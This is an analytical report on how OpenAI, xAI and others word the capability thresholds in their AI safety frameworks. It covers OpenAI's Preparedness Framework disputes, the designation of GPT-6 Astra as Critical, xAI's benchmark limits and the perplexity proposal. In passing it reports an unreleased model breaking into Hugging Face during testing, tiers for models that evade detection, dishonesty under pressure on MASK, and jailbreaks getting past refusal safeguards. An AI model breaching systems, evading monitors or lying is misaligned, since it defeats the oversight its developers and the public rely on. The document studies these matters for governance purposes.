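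The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* classifies the episode under "evading the rules" and argues that the High rating should have triggered the misalignment safeguards. It points to the system card's introduction, where OpenAI wrote that it was "activating the associated safeguards". In the framework, the associated safeguards include those against misalignment.

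The accusation had legal weight because California's Senate Bill 53 had taken effect in January. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that a violation could lead to millions of dollars in fines and that the case might be the first test of the law. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was "confident in our compliance" and that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in the substitute tests, which internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

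Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, rejected the claim of ambiguity. Nolan quotes him as saying, "From reading the relevant docs … it doesn't look ambiguous to me." Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, thought a violation would be especially embarrassing because the law lets companies write their own plan and change it when they like.

The Midas Project has the better reading of the text, but Calvin's claim is too strong. Stein-Perlman had no stake in defending OpenAI, and he found the same ambiguity long before the company needed it. His footnotes also weaken OpenAI's position, because a careful outsider found in one day a problem that the company says it noticed ten months later. OpenAI could have amended the framework during those ten months without breaking any promise. Instead, it explained the safety rule's intended meaning in the same document that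 announced the High rating, when the clarification reduced its own obligations.

The reading mattered because OpenAI had no adequate alternative in place. It had been monitoring its internal use of coding models for five months, but it reviewed their activity only afterwards. The monitoring suggested that the model rarely misbehaved, but OpenAI conceded that it could not prevent harm in the way a Safeguards Report for internal deployment would require. If the framework required the safeguards, OpenAI had by its own account not met the requirement, unless it could rely on the model's lack of autonomy.

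The safeguards apply to large-scale use inside OpenAI, so selling the model to customers would not by itself have required them. The framework does not specify how many staff or copies of a model make a deployment "large-scale", so OpenAI would also have to interpret that term if the question arose again.

### Later changes

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In May 2026, before any public ruling on the phrase, OpenAI (2026) published a separate policy for meeting legal requirements, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it now designates as its framework under California's law. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as the "foundation" of its approach.

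The new policy repeats most of the High wording for cyberattacks as "Tier 2", but adds that the model must give "substantial capability uplift" to "small organizations". It calls its tiers "measurable thresholds" but does not define "substantial" or "reasonably hardened". It omits the phrase about long-range autonomy and the requirement for misalignment safeguards at this level, so a group making The Midas Project's complaint today would have to argue from a legal text without the disputed requirement. Autonomy now appears in a table on loss of control, where a Tier 2 model matches an expert on "complex, sustained tasks" and can also reliably evade detection. OpenAI calls these tiers "exploratory", except for risks from AI self-improvement.

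The Preparedness Framework still contained the disputed wording in July, when one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Fortune (2026) reported that experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards for internal deployment. OpenAI was not monitoring the model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

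The February dispute may have distracted from a wider gap in the safeguards requirement. Even if every High model needs misalignment safeguards, the requirement covers only "deployment", and a model under test might not count as deployed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, separates training and testing from internal deployment, which it describes as staff using models for practical work. If "deployment" had the same meaning in version 2, neither reading of the autonomy phrase would have required the safeguards during the test that led to the breach.

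On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes its new safeguards to the breach and to early evidence that another model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI kept using the existing framework during the rewrite, and two weeks later its *Path to Astra* applied that framework's Critical threshold to Astra. Constantin reports that when OpenAI trains its most capable models by trial and error, it now requires monitoring that samples every token (a small unit of text). The monitoring aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds about 20% to the computing cost.

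By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal deployments in which models use tools, whether or not the models had long-range autonomy. This moved its practice towards the reading it had rejected in February. However, monitoring is only one of the safeguards against misalignment, and a company can change a practice more easily than a published requirement.

### The thresholds for AI self-improvement

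OpenAI also has two thresholds for AI research, in a category it calls AI self-improvement. A model is High if its impact is equivalent to giving each OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with those researchers' position in 2024.

This wording specifies who receives the help, a baseline year and a person to compare the model with. It does not specify how to measure "impact", and an assistant helps some researchers more than others. Suppose one researcher spends 60% of her time on engineering, another spends 20%, and each gets an assistant who does engineering as fast as she does. The assistant would save the first researcher more time.

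- The first researcher and her assistant can produce twice as much as she did alone. Doubling her output takes 1.2 people's time in engineering and 0.8 in research, so the assistant works full-time on engineering and she does the rest.
- The second researcher hands over all his engineering and spends his whole week on research, which used to take 80% of it. His output rises by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25, and the assistant is idle most of the time.

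The same assistant therefore doubles one person's output and raises the other's by a quarter. OpenAI would have to decide whether to average these effects, and whether to measure completed work or progress towards better models.

OpenAI used a shorter version of the threshold for GPT-5.3-Codex, "equivalent to a performant mid-career research engineer". This describes the model's skill, whereas the framework describes its effect on the whole research staff. The two tests fit the shorter version because they measured skill. The model had to reproduce changes that engineers had made to a large internal codebase, and to diagnose 20 problems that had each delayed a major project at OpenAI by at least a day. It did about as well as GPT-5.2-Codex on the first test and slightly worse on the second, and OpenAI ruled out High. The results are reasonable evidence that the model was not skilled enough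 to meet the shorter version, but a less skilled model could still have a large total effect if every researcher used it all day.

A model is Critical if it can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with "fully automated AI R&D". OpenAI defines this as either an agent that works as a "superhuman research-scientist" (the "leading indicator") or a model that causes a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months" (the "lagging indicator"). OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of a generation, and four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024.

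The lagging indicator is more precise than most thresholds because it gives a multiple, a baseline year and an example. But it does not specify how much improvement counts as a generation, so OpenAI would have to judge whether two future models were as far apart as o1 and o3. It also does not require full automation, even though it is part of a definition of full automation. A company could reach the fivefold pace while its staff still chose every experiment and AI did the rest.

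The lagging indicator is met only after that speed has lasted "several months", and OpenAI could make a lot of progress in that time. In three months, or 13 weeks, it would complete 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 generations, which would have taken 65 weeks at the 2024 pace. In six months it would make as much progress as in two and a half years at the 2024 pace. OpenAI must halt development when a model is Critical, but a halt based on the lagging indicator alone would come after most of the acceleration the halt was meant to prevent. The leading indicator could trigger the halt earlier, but OpenAI does not specify which tasks a superhuman research scientist has to do, or how much better than people it has to be.

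For High, OpenAI requires only stronger security, mainly against theft of the model, which is less than it requires for High in the other categories. Stein-Perlman thought the High threshold was low enough to be a useful warning, but tentatively wished that it also triggered misalignment safeguards for internal use. That would make sense, since OpenAI says its concern in this category is losing control of the AI system, and the models that speed up its research are used inside the company.

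### The automated research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The job title does not show whether the system had reached High. Although an intern is junior to a mid-career engineer, an assistant that finishes small tasks for every researcher at any hour might have as much impact as giving each of them a mid-career engineer. Judging this would require evidence of how much more the research staff achieved than in 2024.

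Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes an OpenAI blog post from that month as saying that "fully autonomous RSI [recursive self-improvement] is not happening today". This comes close to denying that OpenAI had reached the Critical threshold, though it does not address the lagging indicator, which people and AI could meet together. It also leaves open whether OpenAI had reached the High threshold, because a model can reach High without working autonomously.

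OpenAI's new legal policy does not resolve the question either. OpenAI warns that the loss-of-control tiers are exploratory, except for self-improvement. But the tiers describe skill, autonomy and stealth, and do not include the comparison with giving every researcher an assistant or the fivefold pace.

### What the three companies count

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all want to know when AI begins to drive its own development, but they measure different things. The table uses the wording from version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's.

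| Company | Help given | Staff replaced | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: equivalent to a mid-career research engineer assistant for every researcher | Critical: a superhuman research-scientist agent (no number of staff) | Critical: a generation in a fifth of the 2024 time, for several months |
| Anthropic | Not counted | All its research scientists and engineers, at a competitive cost | Twice the pace expected without significant AI contributions |
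| Google DeepMind | Not counted | The work of "any team" focused on improving AI capabilities, at a comparable cost | "Substantially" faster than historical rates |

Suppose AI doubles the output of every researcher at a company, replaces nobody and makes progress 1.4 times as fast. The company has probably reached OpenAI's High threshold but has not reached Anthropic's. It may have reached Google DeepMind's acceleration level, depending on what "substantially" means. If AI later makes progress three times as fast, and continuing the trend could speed it up further, the company also crosses Anthropic's threshold but remains well short of OpenAI's fivefold pace.

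## OpenAI's Critical cybersecurity threshold and GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. This was the first time OpenAI had designated a model Critical. It applied the framework's April 2025 wording, which leaves most of the important terms undefined.

### The two ways to reach Critical

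A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a software flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. Under version 2 of the framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- Exploit condition: with the help of tools, the model can find unknown flaws and develop working exploits of "all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and "without human intervention".
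- Attack condition: the model can plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies" for attacks on "hardened targets" when someone gives it "only a high level desired goal".

OpenAI defines none of the quoted terms, although it describes the risks it has in mind and gives a few examples.

The threshold gives no number for "many", and it is unclear whether to count individual systems or kinds of software. If a model succeeds against 8 of 20 hardened systems, and all 8 are web browsers, it may have succeeded against many systems but only one kind of software. OpenAI's description of the risk mentions exploits for "all software", which suggests that variety matters as well as number.

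The High threshold covers "reasonably hardened" targets, so a Critical model presumably has to beat stronger defences, but OpenAI does not say how strong. "Real-world" is clearer, since it excludes simulated networks. A "critical" system could be one that controls something dangerous, such as a power station, or one that many people rely on, such as a popular browser. OpenAI's examples of military and industrial systems suggest the first meaning. The difference matters because OpenAI later tested Astra on a browser and an operating system.

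"All severity levels" is ambiguous. Security researchers commonly rate flaws from low to critical, and the phrase could mean that the model must produce exploits at every level or that exploits at any level count. Under the looser reading, a model that found only minor flaws would qualify if it found them in enough systems, which OpenAI surely does not intend.

"Without human intervention" cannot exclude all human involvement, because someone has to start the model and give it tools. It is less clear whether a person may restart a stalled run or point out a promising lead. OpenAI also sets no minimum success rate. Even a low rate can be dangerous, because an attacker can run a model repeatedly. If a model succeeds in 2% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. An evaluator could reasonably judge that model able to develop exploits,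 or too unreliable to meet the threshold.

The attack condition depends mostly on the word "novel", because it does not include "many", "real-world" or "critical". OpenAI's examples of novel operations include those that use new zero-days. If one new zero-day is enough to make a strategy novel, a model could reach Critical by completing a few attacks, each using a flaw it had found itself. If the whole plan has to be new, evaluators would have to compare it with every earlier attack, many of which victims and attackers keep secret.

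### The evidence for the designation

OpenAI first raised the possibility on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It wrote that internal tests and expert assessments had led it to conclude the night before that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability, but it published no scores. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stressed that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model. On 18 August, OpenAI again called its evidence preliminary and added no test results. In the 25 days between the first statement and the designation, OpenAI told the public almost nothing about what Astra could do, though it said a lot about its new safeguards.

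The evidence came with the designation on 1 September, when OpenAI wrote that it "now" believed Astra met the threshold. This was a stronger claim than OpenAI had made about ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex, which it designated as High as a precaution.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of developing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, where a model has seen test material during training, so it built a newer version from 20 high-severity flaws that became public more recently in V8, a component of Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated High. During the test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

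Most of this benchmark evidence is indirect because it involves known flaws, not zero-days. The two unreported flaws are direct evidence, as are the expert-led assessments of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In both assessments, Astra found unknown flaws and turned them into working exploits. The table compares the exploit condition with OpenAI's plain-language version and the evidence in the announcement.

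| Exploit condition | OpenAI's plain-language version | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Tool-augmented" model | "With the right tools and access" | Benchmark results for a version with fewer restrictions than the standard product |
| "Functional zero-day exploits" | Unknown flaws and "ways to exploit them" | Working exploits for unknown flaws |
| "All severity levels" | Left out | High-severity flaws in the newer benchmark; no breakdown for the expert tests |
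| "Many" systems | "Many" systems | One browser and one operating system, plus the V8 benchmark |
| "Hardened real-world critical systems" | "Well-protected systems" | Both systems in the expert tests were hardened |
| "Without human intervention" | "Without a person guiding each step" | No account of how much the experts helped |

The evidence is strongest for zero-day exploits and weakest for "many". OpenAI could argue that browsers and operating systems are among the best-defended software in common use, so a model that can defeat both can probably defeat many easier targets. This is plausible, but OpenAI did not make that argument in the announcement. OpenAI also used private tests and presented ExploitBench as only one example, so it may have had evidence about more systems.

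OpenAI did not say which of the two conditions Astra had met. It published no test in which the model was given a general goal and planned and carried out a complete attack on an organisation, so the public case for the designation rests on the exploit condition.

### Whether the paraphrase describes the same ability

Any model that meets the exploit condition also fits OpenAI's plain-language paraphrase, but a model could fit the paraphrase without meeting the condition. If a model needed 50 steps to develop an exploit and a person helped with three of them, it would fit the paraphrase because nobody guided each step, but it would not meet the condition because a person intervened. A model that could attack only well-protected systems of no great importance would also fit the paraphrase but fall short of the threshold.

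The added word "access" is also ambiguous. It could mean access to a version of Astra with fewer restrictions, or access to the system under attack, which would make the task easier. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, giving reporters almost the same description without the phrase about tools and access. Help Net Security's summary loosened the wording further, describing the threshold as requiring "little or no human guidance" and calling the attacks "sophisticated" instead of "novel".

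The paraphrase is closer to the published evidence than the threshold is, because it leaves out severity and does not require the systems to be critical. It is also harder to distinguish from High. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, which OpenAI wrote while preparing for its first High models, explained that High included models able to develop working zero-day remote exploits. If both levels include zero-days, the difference between them depends largely on how many systems the model can attack, how well defended they are and how much help it needs. OpenAI has not specified any of these. Its tests show that Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but not where the threshold lies between them.

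As with ChatGPT agent, OpenAI had good reason to act on incomplete evidence. But it did not explain how its results satisfied the word "many", so it could rate another model with similar results differently, and outsiders would have no stated rule to cite if they objected.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) later published more direct evidence on the attack condition. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised the institute's hardest simulated network without human help. The network had stronger security controls than an earlier simulation, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the test measured their underlying ability rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

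*OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while an unrelated technical fault cut one short. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Eleven successes in a row are good evidence that GPT-6 Astra is reliable on this network, because the chance of such a result would be less than 5% if its true success rate were below 76%. But repeated runs on one network cannot show how many other networks the model could compromise.

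A configuration error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, although they had no login credentials. The models did not have to break in from outside, so the runs did not cover an attack from end to end. It is also uncertain whether the strategies were "novel". The models found routes that the designers had not planned, but an unplanned route can still rely on familiar techniques.

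AISI consulted the UK's National Cyber Security Centre when it built its harder simulations. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes the centre's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, as saying that the results do not prove AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today". They also do not show that a model could evade a capable security team. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

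The test supports OpenAI's general judgement that Astra was far more capable than its predecessor. It does not show whether Astra met either condition, because the exploit condition requires real-world systems and the models began this attack partway through. AISI published the results on 1 December, three months after OpenAI made its decision.

### The requirement to halt development

OpenAI has committed to halting development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet "a Critical standard". The framework's appendix describes only the High standard, so OpenAI had to write the stricter Critical standard when Astra already existed.

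On 7 August, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls and allowed other work to continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, "as required" by the framework. On 28 August, four days before the designation, OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra, saying that its new safety and security requirements were in place.

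This is compatible with the text if the new controls were the Critical standard, because the halt ends once OpenAI has specified that standard. The public cannot easily check whether they were. In September, OpenAI wrote that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and that the model refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals are only one of several layers of protection, so 91.5% could be enough, but OpenAI did not publish a minimum refusal rate for a Critical model to compare it with.

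OpenAI was clearer about misalignment. It said that Astra needed safeguards against unauthorised actions during internal development and external release. It did not make this requirement depend on long-range autonomy, so the ambiguity behind the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex did not affect Astra.

### The unfinished rewrite

OpenAI announced the rewrite in August in response to the Hugging Face breach and the early evidence about Astra. It argued that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they become more capable. It wanted the new framework to combine monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment, and to better reflect what future models can do and where they operate. According to Constantin, OpenAI said the existing framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI did not cite unclear threshold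 wording as a reason in its announcement.

The rewrite also came later than OpenAI had expected. In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, though it did not promise to. It then applied the Critical threshold to a real model before making the revision it had thought it would need.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of its April 2025 thresholds by early December 2026, so the Critical wording, including "many" and "without human intervention", seems to remain in force. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, OpenAI said it was still "working on a framework" to codify its new practices, including structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November, it described safety reviews that a model must pass before moving from research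 to internal use and then to release. On 30 November, it proposed industry-wide capability limits, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), but this was an appeal to other developers, not a revision of its own thresholds.

Critical is also the framework's highest level, so the current wording doesn't distinguish Astra from more capable successors. In AISI's test, a successful run cost a median of $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, according to Mathur, which makes the newer model more useful to an attacker with little money. OpenAI says it held back another successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because meeting its safety standards needed more time, so that decision seems to have depended on the model's safeguards and behaviour rather than its capability level.

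## Numerical thresholds: xAI's benchmark limits and OpenAI's perplexity proposal

OpenAI could have avoided the uncertainty over "many" by specifying a number of systems. In 2025, xAI, which develops the Grok models, set numerical limits on its models' behaviour in tests, but it dropped them within a year. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that all developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI has not said what perplexity limit it would choose.

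### xAI's limits from 2025 to 2026

xAI (2025) released a draft risk management framework in February 2025. For six tests of dangerous knowledge or skill, it wrote "X%" in place of a limit and gave an example of what X might be.

| Test | Example limit | Reference score |
|---|---|---|
| Practical virology questions | 15% | 22.1% for the average expert, 35.4% for the best models |
| Multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology | 65% | 82.2% for GPT-4 |
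| Repairing laboratory protocols | 50% | 79% for human experts |
| Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | 20% | 38.4% for the average expert |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | 30% | 35% for the leading model |
| Multiple-choice questions on hazardous cybersecurity | 50% | 55.3% for GPT-4 |

Every model score that xAI gave for comparison was already above the example limit. xAI was surely not planning to build models weaker than GPT-4, so it probably meant to test Grok with safeguards that would make it refuse many of the questions. A low score would then show that Grok withholds dangerous knowledge rather than lacks it.

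In the final text of 20 August, xAI (2025) still listed most of these tests but set no limits on them. It set two other limits as conditions for deploying a model:

- The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The questions come from an internal test that xAI developed with SecureBio.
- The model must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

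xAI (2025) renamed the document in December, when it updated the text to comply with California's Senate Bill 53, and kept both limits. xAI (2026) removed them in a version that took effect on 30 June 2026.

| Element | Draft, February 2025 | August and December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of dangerous ability | Example limits from 15% to 65% | No limits | No limits |
| Restricted questions answered | No limit | Fewer than 1 in 20 | No limit |
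| Dishonesty on MASK | Example limit of 50% | Less than 1 in 2 | No limit |
| Harm of most concern | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | August: as in the draft. December: death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage | No number |

In the June version, xAI reviews "risk tiers" for each kind of risk, adds "appropriate safety margins" and makes an "overall judgment" based on all the evidence. It does not publish the tiers or the size of the margins. It also says that frontier models can already give "meaningful uplift" to cyberattackers, without defining "meaningful".

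The new text is better in some ways. The methods it lists as possible include uplift studies and estimates of the probability and severity of harm, which are closer to what a threshold is meant to prevent than a refusal rate is. But a reader can no longer tell which result would stop a release. xAI did not explain in the new text why it removed the numbers. California's law gives companies one reason to avoid numbers. It requires companies to follow their published frameworks, and it is much easier to prove that a company exceeded 1 in 20 than that it misjudged an "appropriate" margin.

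### xAI's reasons for measuring behaviour

xAI argued in 2025 that AI risks are harder to manage than those in fields such as aerospace engineering, because nobody can anticipate every use of a model and most conversations with it are private. It therefore concentrated on individual behaviours that make many different scenarios more or less likely.

For biological and chemical weapons, xAI identified steps that an attacker would need to complete, such as getting around supply controls, acquiring a pathogen and using certain laboratory methods. It then added filters to block conversations about those steps. The share of restricted questions that the model still answers is a natural measure of whether the safeguards work. xAI considered loss-of-control scenarios too speculative to specify precisely, so it measured tendencies that might make them worse, such as deception.

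The argument about weapons is reasonable, since an attacker can't use knowledge that a model never reveals. The limit also puts a number on one of the things other frameworks define most vaguely. It amounts to a minimum refusal rate of just over 95% on xAI's own questions, whereas OpenAI published no minimum for GPT-6 Astra.

### Whether the limits track serious harm

The answer rate gives every answer the same weight. Suppose the test has 200 restricted questions. A model that answers nine (4.5%) is within the limit even if all nine explain the hardest step in making a weapon, while a model that answers 11 (5.5%) is over the limit even if its answers contain only textbook material.

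The rate also depends on the choice of questions. If a model answers 9 of 100 subtle questions, its rate is 9%. If xAI adds 100 blatant requests that the model always refuses, the rate falls to 4.5%, although the model is no safer. Outsiders cannot check for this because the test is internal.

The limit also does not become stricter as models improve. Two models that each answer 4% of the questions get the same result, even if one gives muddled advice and the other gives expert instructions. The limit therefore does not measure how much an answer would help, whereas an uplift trial tries to.

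Attackers can also keep trying, as they can with exploits. If each attempt has a 4% chance of getting an answer, 20 independent attempts have about a 56% chance of getting at least one, although in practice a filter that recognises the topic might block them all. xAI did not specify whether the limit applied only to ordinary questions or also to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

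This omission matters because xAI measures the two separately. For its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), xAI tested refusals with thousands of requests for help with crimes, first as ordinary messages and then with jailbreaks, and had another model grade the responses. The *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the newer model refuses "almost all harmful requests in chat mode", even under attack. The jailbreaks in that test were single messages, so the result is weaker evidence of how the model handles an attacker who persists through a long conversation.

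The dishonesty limit is weaker still, since a model that lied in 49% of cases would meet it. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique from the newsletter AI Lab Watch, argues that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". A model that repeats a false claim under user pressure is unreliable, but this is poor evidence about whether it would try to escape its developer's control.

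xAI also did not apply the limit consistently. It argued that the MASK results for Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, raised no serious concerns because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. It would hardly have needed this argument if the model had been within the limit. The same critique, as posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that the framework made no exception for coding models, and questions why such models should be exempt when the concern is loss of control. The December text gave xAI a broader way out, since it allowed that a release's expected benefits might outweigh the risks identified by a benchmark.

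The critique concludes that meeting either limit is little evidence of safety. This is right about MASK but slightly too harsh about the restricted questions. A model that answered half of them would clearly have poor safeguards, so the test can identify a bad system even though passing it doesn't show that a system is good enough.

### How perplexity works

During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text that was not in its training data.

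Suppose a text has *n* tokens, and *p*₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token before seeing it, *p*₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. Then:

perplexity = (1 ÷ (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*)

If a model gives the correct token a probability of 1/4 every time, its perplexity is 4, which is the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely tokens. A model that gives one correct token a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8 also has a perplexity of (2 × 8)^(1/2) = 4. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

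Researchers usually report the logarithm of this number, called log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss:

log-perplexity = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

Pachocki published OpenAI's scores in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. The test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The perplexities below assume natural logarithms, the usual choice in machine learning.

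| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability that Pachocki associates with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model, unnamed | About 0.76 | 2.1 | "Groundbreaking results" in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown, but possibly transformative |

### The case for a perplexity limit

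Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not to exceed a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a specific milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

Pachocki argues that perplexity stays informative for longer than most tests. Benchmarks for GPT-2 were useless by the time of GPT-4, but researchers can still compare the two models' predictions on suitable text. A perplexity limit would also apply whatever had caused the improvement, whereas Anthropic had to estimate how much of its research acceleration came from AI to apply its AI research threshold. Pachocki thinks AI could produce an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, faster than monitoring could improve.

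Perplexity also reflects improvements in methods, which compute thresholds miss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason. Mowshowitz considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures, and wants Anthropic and Google to publish their scores even if outsiders cannot yet compare them between companies.

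### The weaknesses Pachocki concedes

Developers train on different data and test on different text, so their perplexity scores are hard to compare. They also divide text into tokens differently, which changes the score even when predictions are equally good. Suppose two models give the same overall probability to a line of code, and the negative logarithm of that probability is 20. If one model divides the line into 25 tokens, its log-perplexity is 20 ÷ 25 = 0.8. If the other divides it into 20 tokens, its log-perplexity is 1.0. A rule that stops models scoring below 0.9 would stop the first model and allow the second.

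Microsoft showed that comparison is possible when companies cooperate. It tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text, using the same tokenizer, and reported a score of 0.819, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested comparing other companies' models by measuring uncertainty per byte instead of per token, which would give both models in the example above the same score. But companies would still need to agree on the text, and a developer trying to stay within a limit would have reason to choose text its model predicts badly.

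A more serious problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning causes a "drastic increase in capabilities" without lowering perplexity. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's scores changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and infers that nearly all the company's progress in that period came from later training stages and the shift to reasoning models. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology during those years. A limit on perplexity alone would probably have missed that change, and it would encourage developers to seek gains from reasoning instead of pretraining.

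Pachocki also concedes that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. He says nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which scores, and he does not know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. Mowshowitz questions how much of the jump in mathematics the lower score explains, because the models were improving in many other ways at the same time. Without a known link between scores and dangerous abilities, developers have no obvious way to choose a safe limit.

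Finally, the lowest possible score is unknown because some of the text is inherently unpredictable. Pachocki expects small improvements in score to represent larger gains in intelligence as models approach that minimum. If so, a drop of 0.05 would represent a larger gain at 0.70 than at 0.90, and evenly spaced limits would allow increasingly large jumps in ability.

### A measure without a number

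Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, developed the proposal on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) becomes "relative to people". These limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to demonstrate "sufficient" safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

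Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes a description of perplexity as OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". She notes that the proposal did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Pachocki had not given a limit either. OpenAI has therefore proposed a unit of measurement without a threshold. The word "sufficient" is another undefined term of degree.

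Perplexity is also an odd measure for a limit set relative to people. How well a person guesses the next token in OpenAI's code is a poor indicator of their intelligence, so there is no useful human score for comparison. Altman and Brockman acknowledged that interpreting shared standards would "inevitably require some degree of judgment", according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. Altman called the plan a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

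### Precision and validity

A number makes a threshold more precise, because people who see the same result can agree on whether it crosses the line. The threshold's validity, meaning how well it identifies the models that could cause serious harm, still depends on assumptions about what the test measures.

| Measure | What a numerical limit would settle | What must be true for it to track serious harm |
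|---|---|---|
| Restricted questions answered | Whether the model answers too many | The questions resemble attackers' requests, and the few answers that get through are not the most useful ones |
| Dishonesty on MASK | Whether the model lies too often in the test | Lying under pressure predicts attempts to escape human control |
| Perplexity | Whether the model predicts the chosen text too well | Better prediction brings dangerous abilities, and later training adds little |

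Vague wording at least makes the need for judgement obvious, because experts who disagree about whether a model gives "meaningful" help have to discuss what the model can do. But if the limit is 5% of restricted questions and the model answers 4%, everyone can agree that it has passed without asking whether those answers would help someone make a weapon. The developer used judgement earlier, when it chose the questions and the limit, and readers may never see the reasons for those choices.

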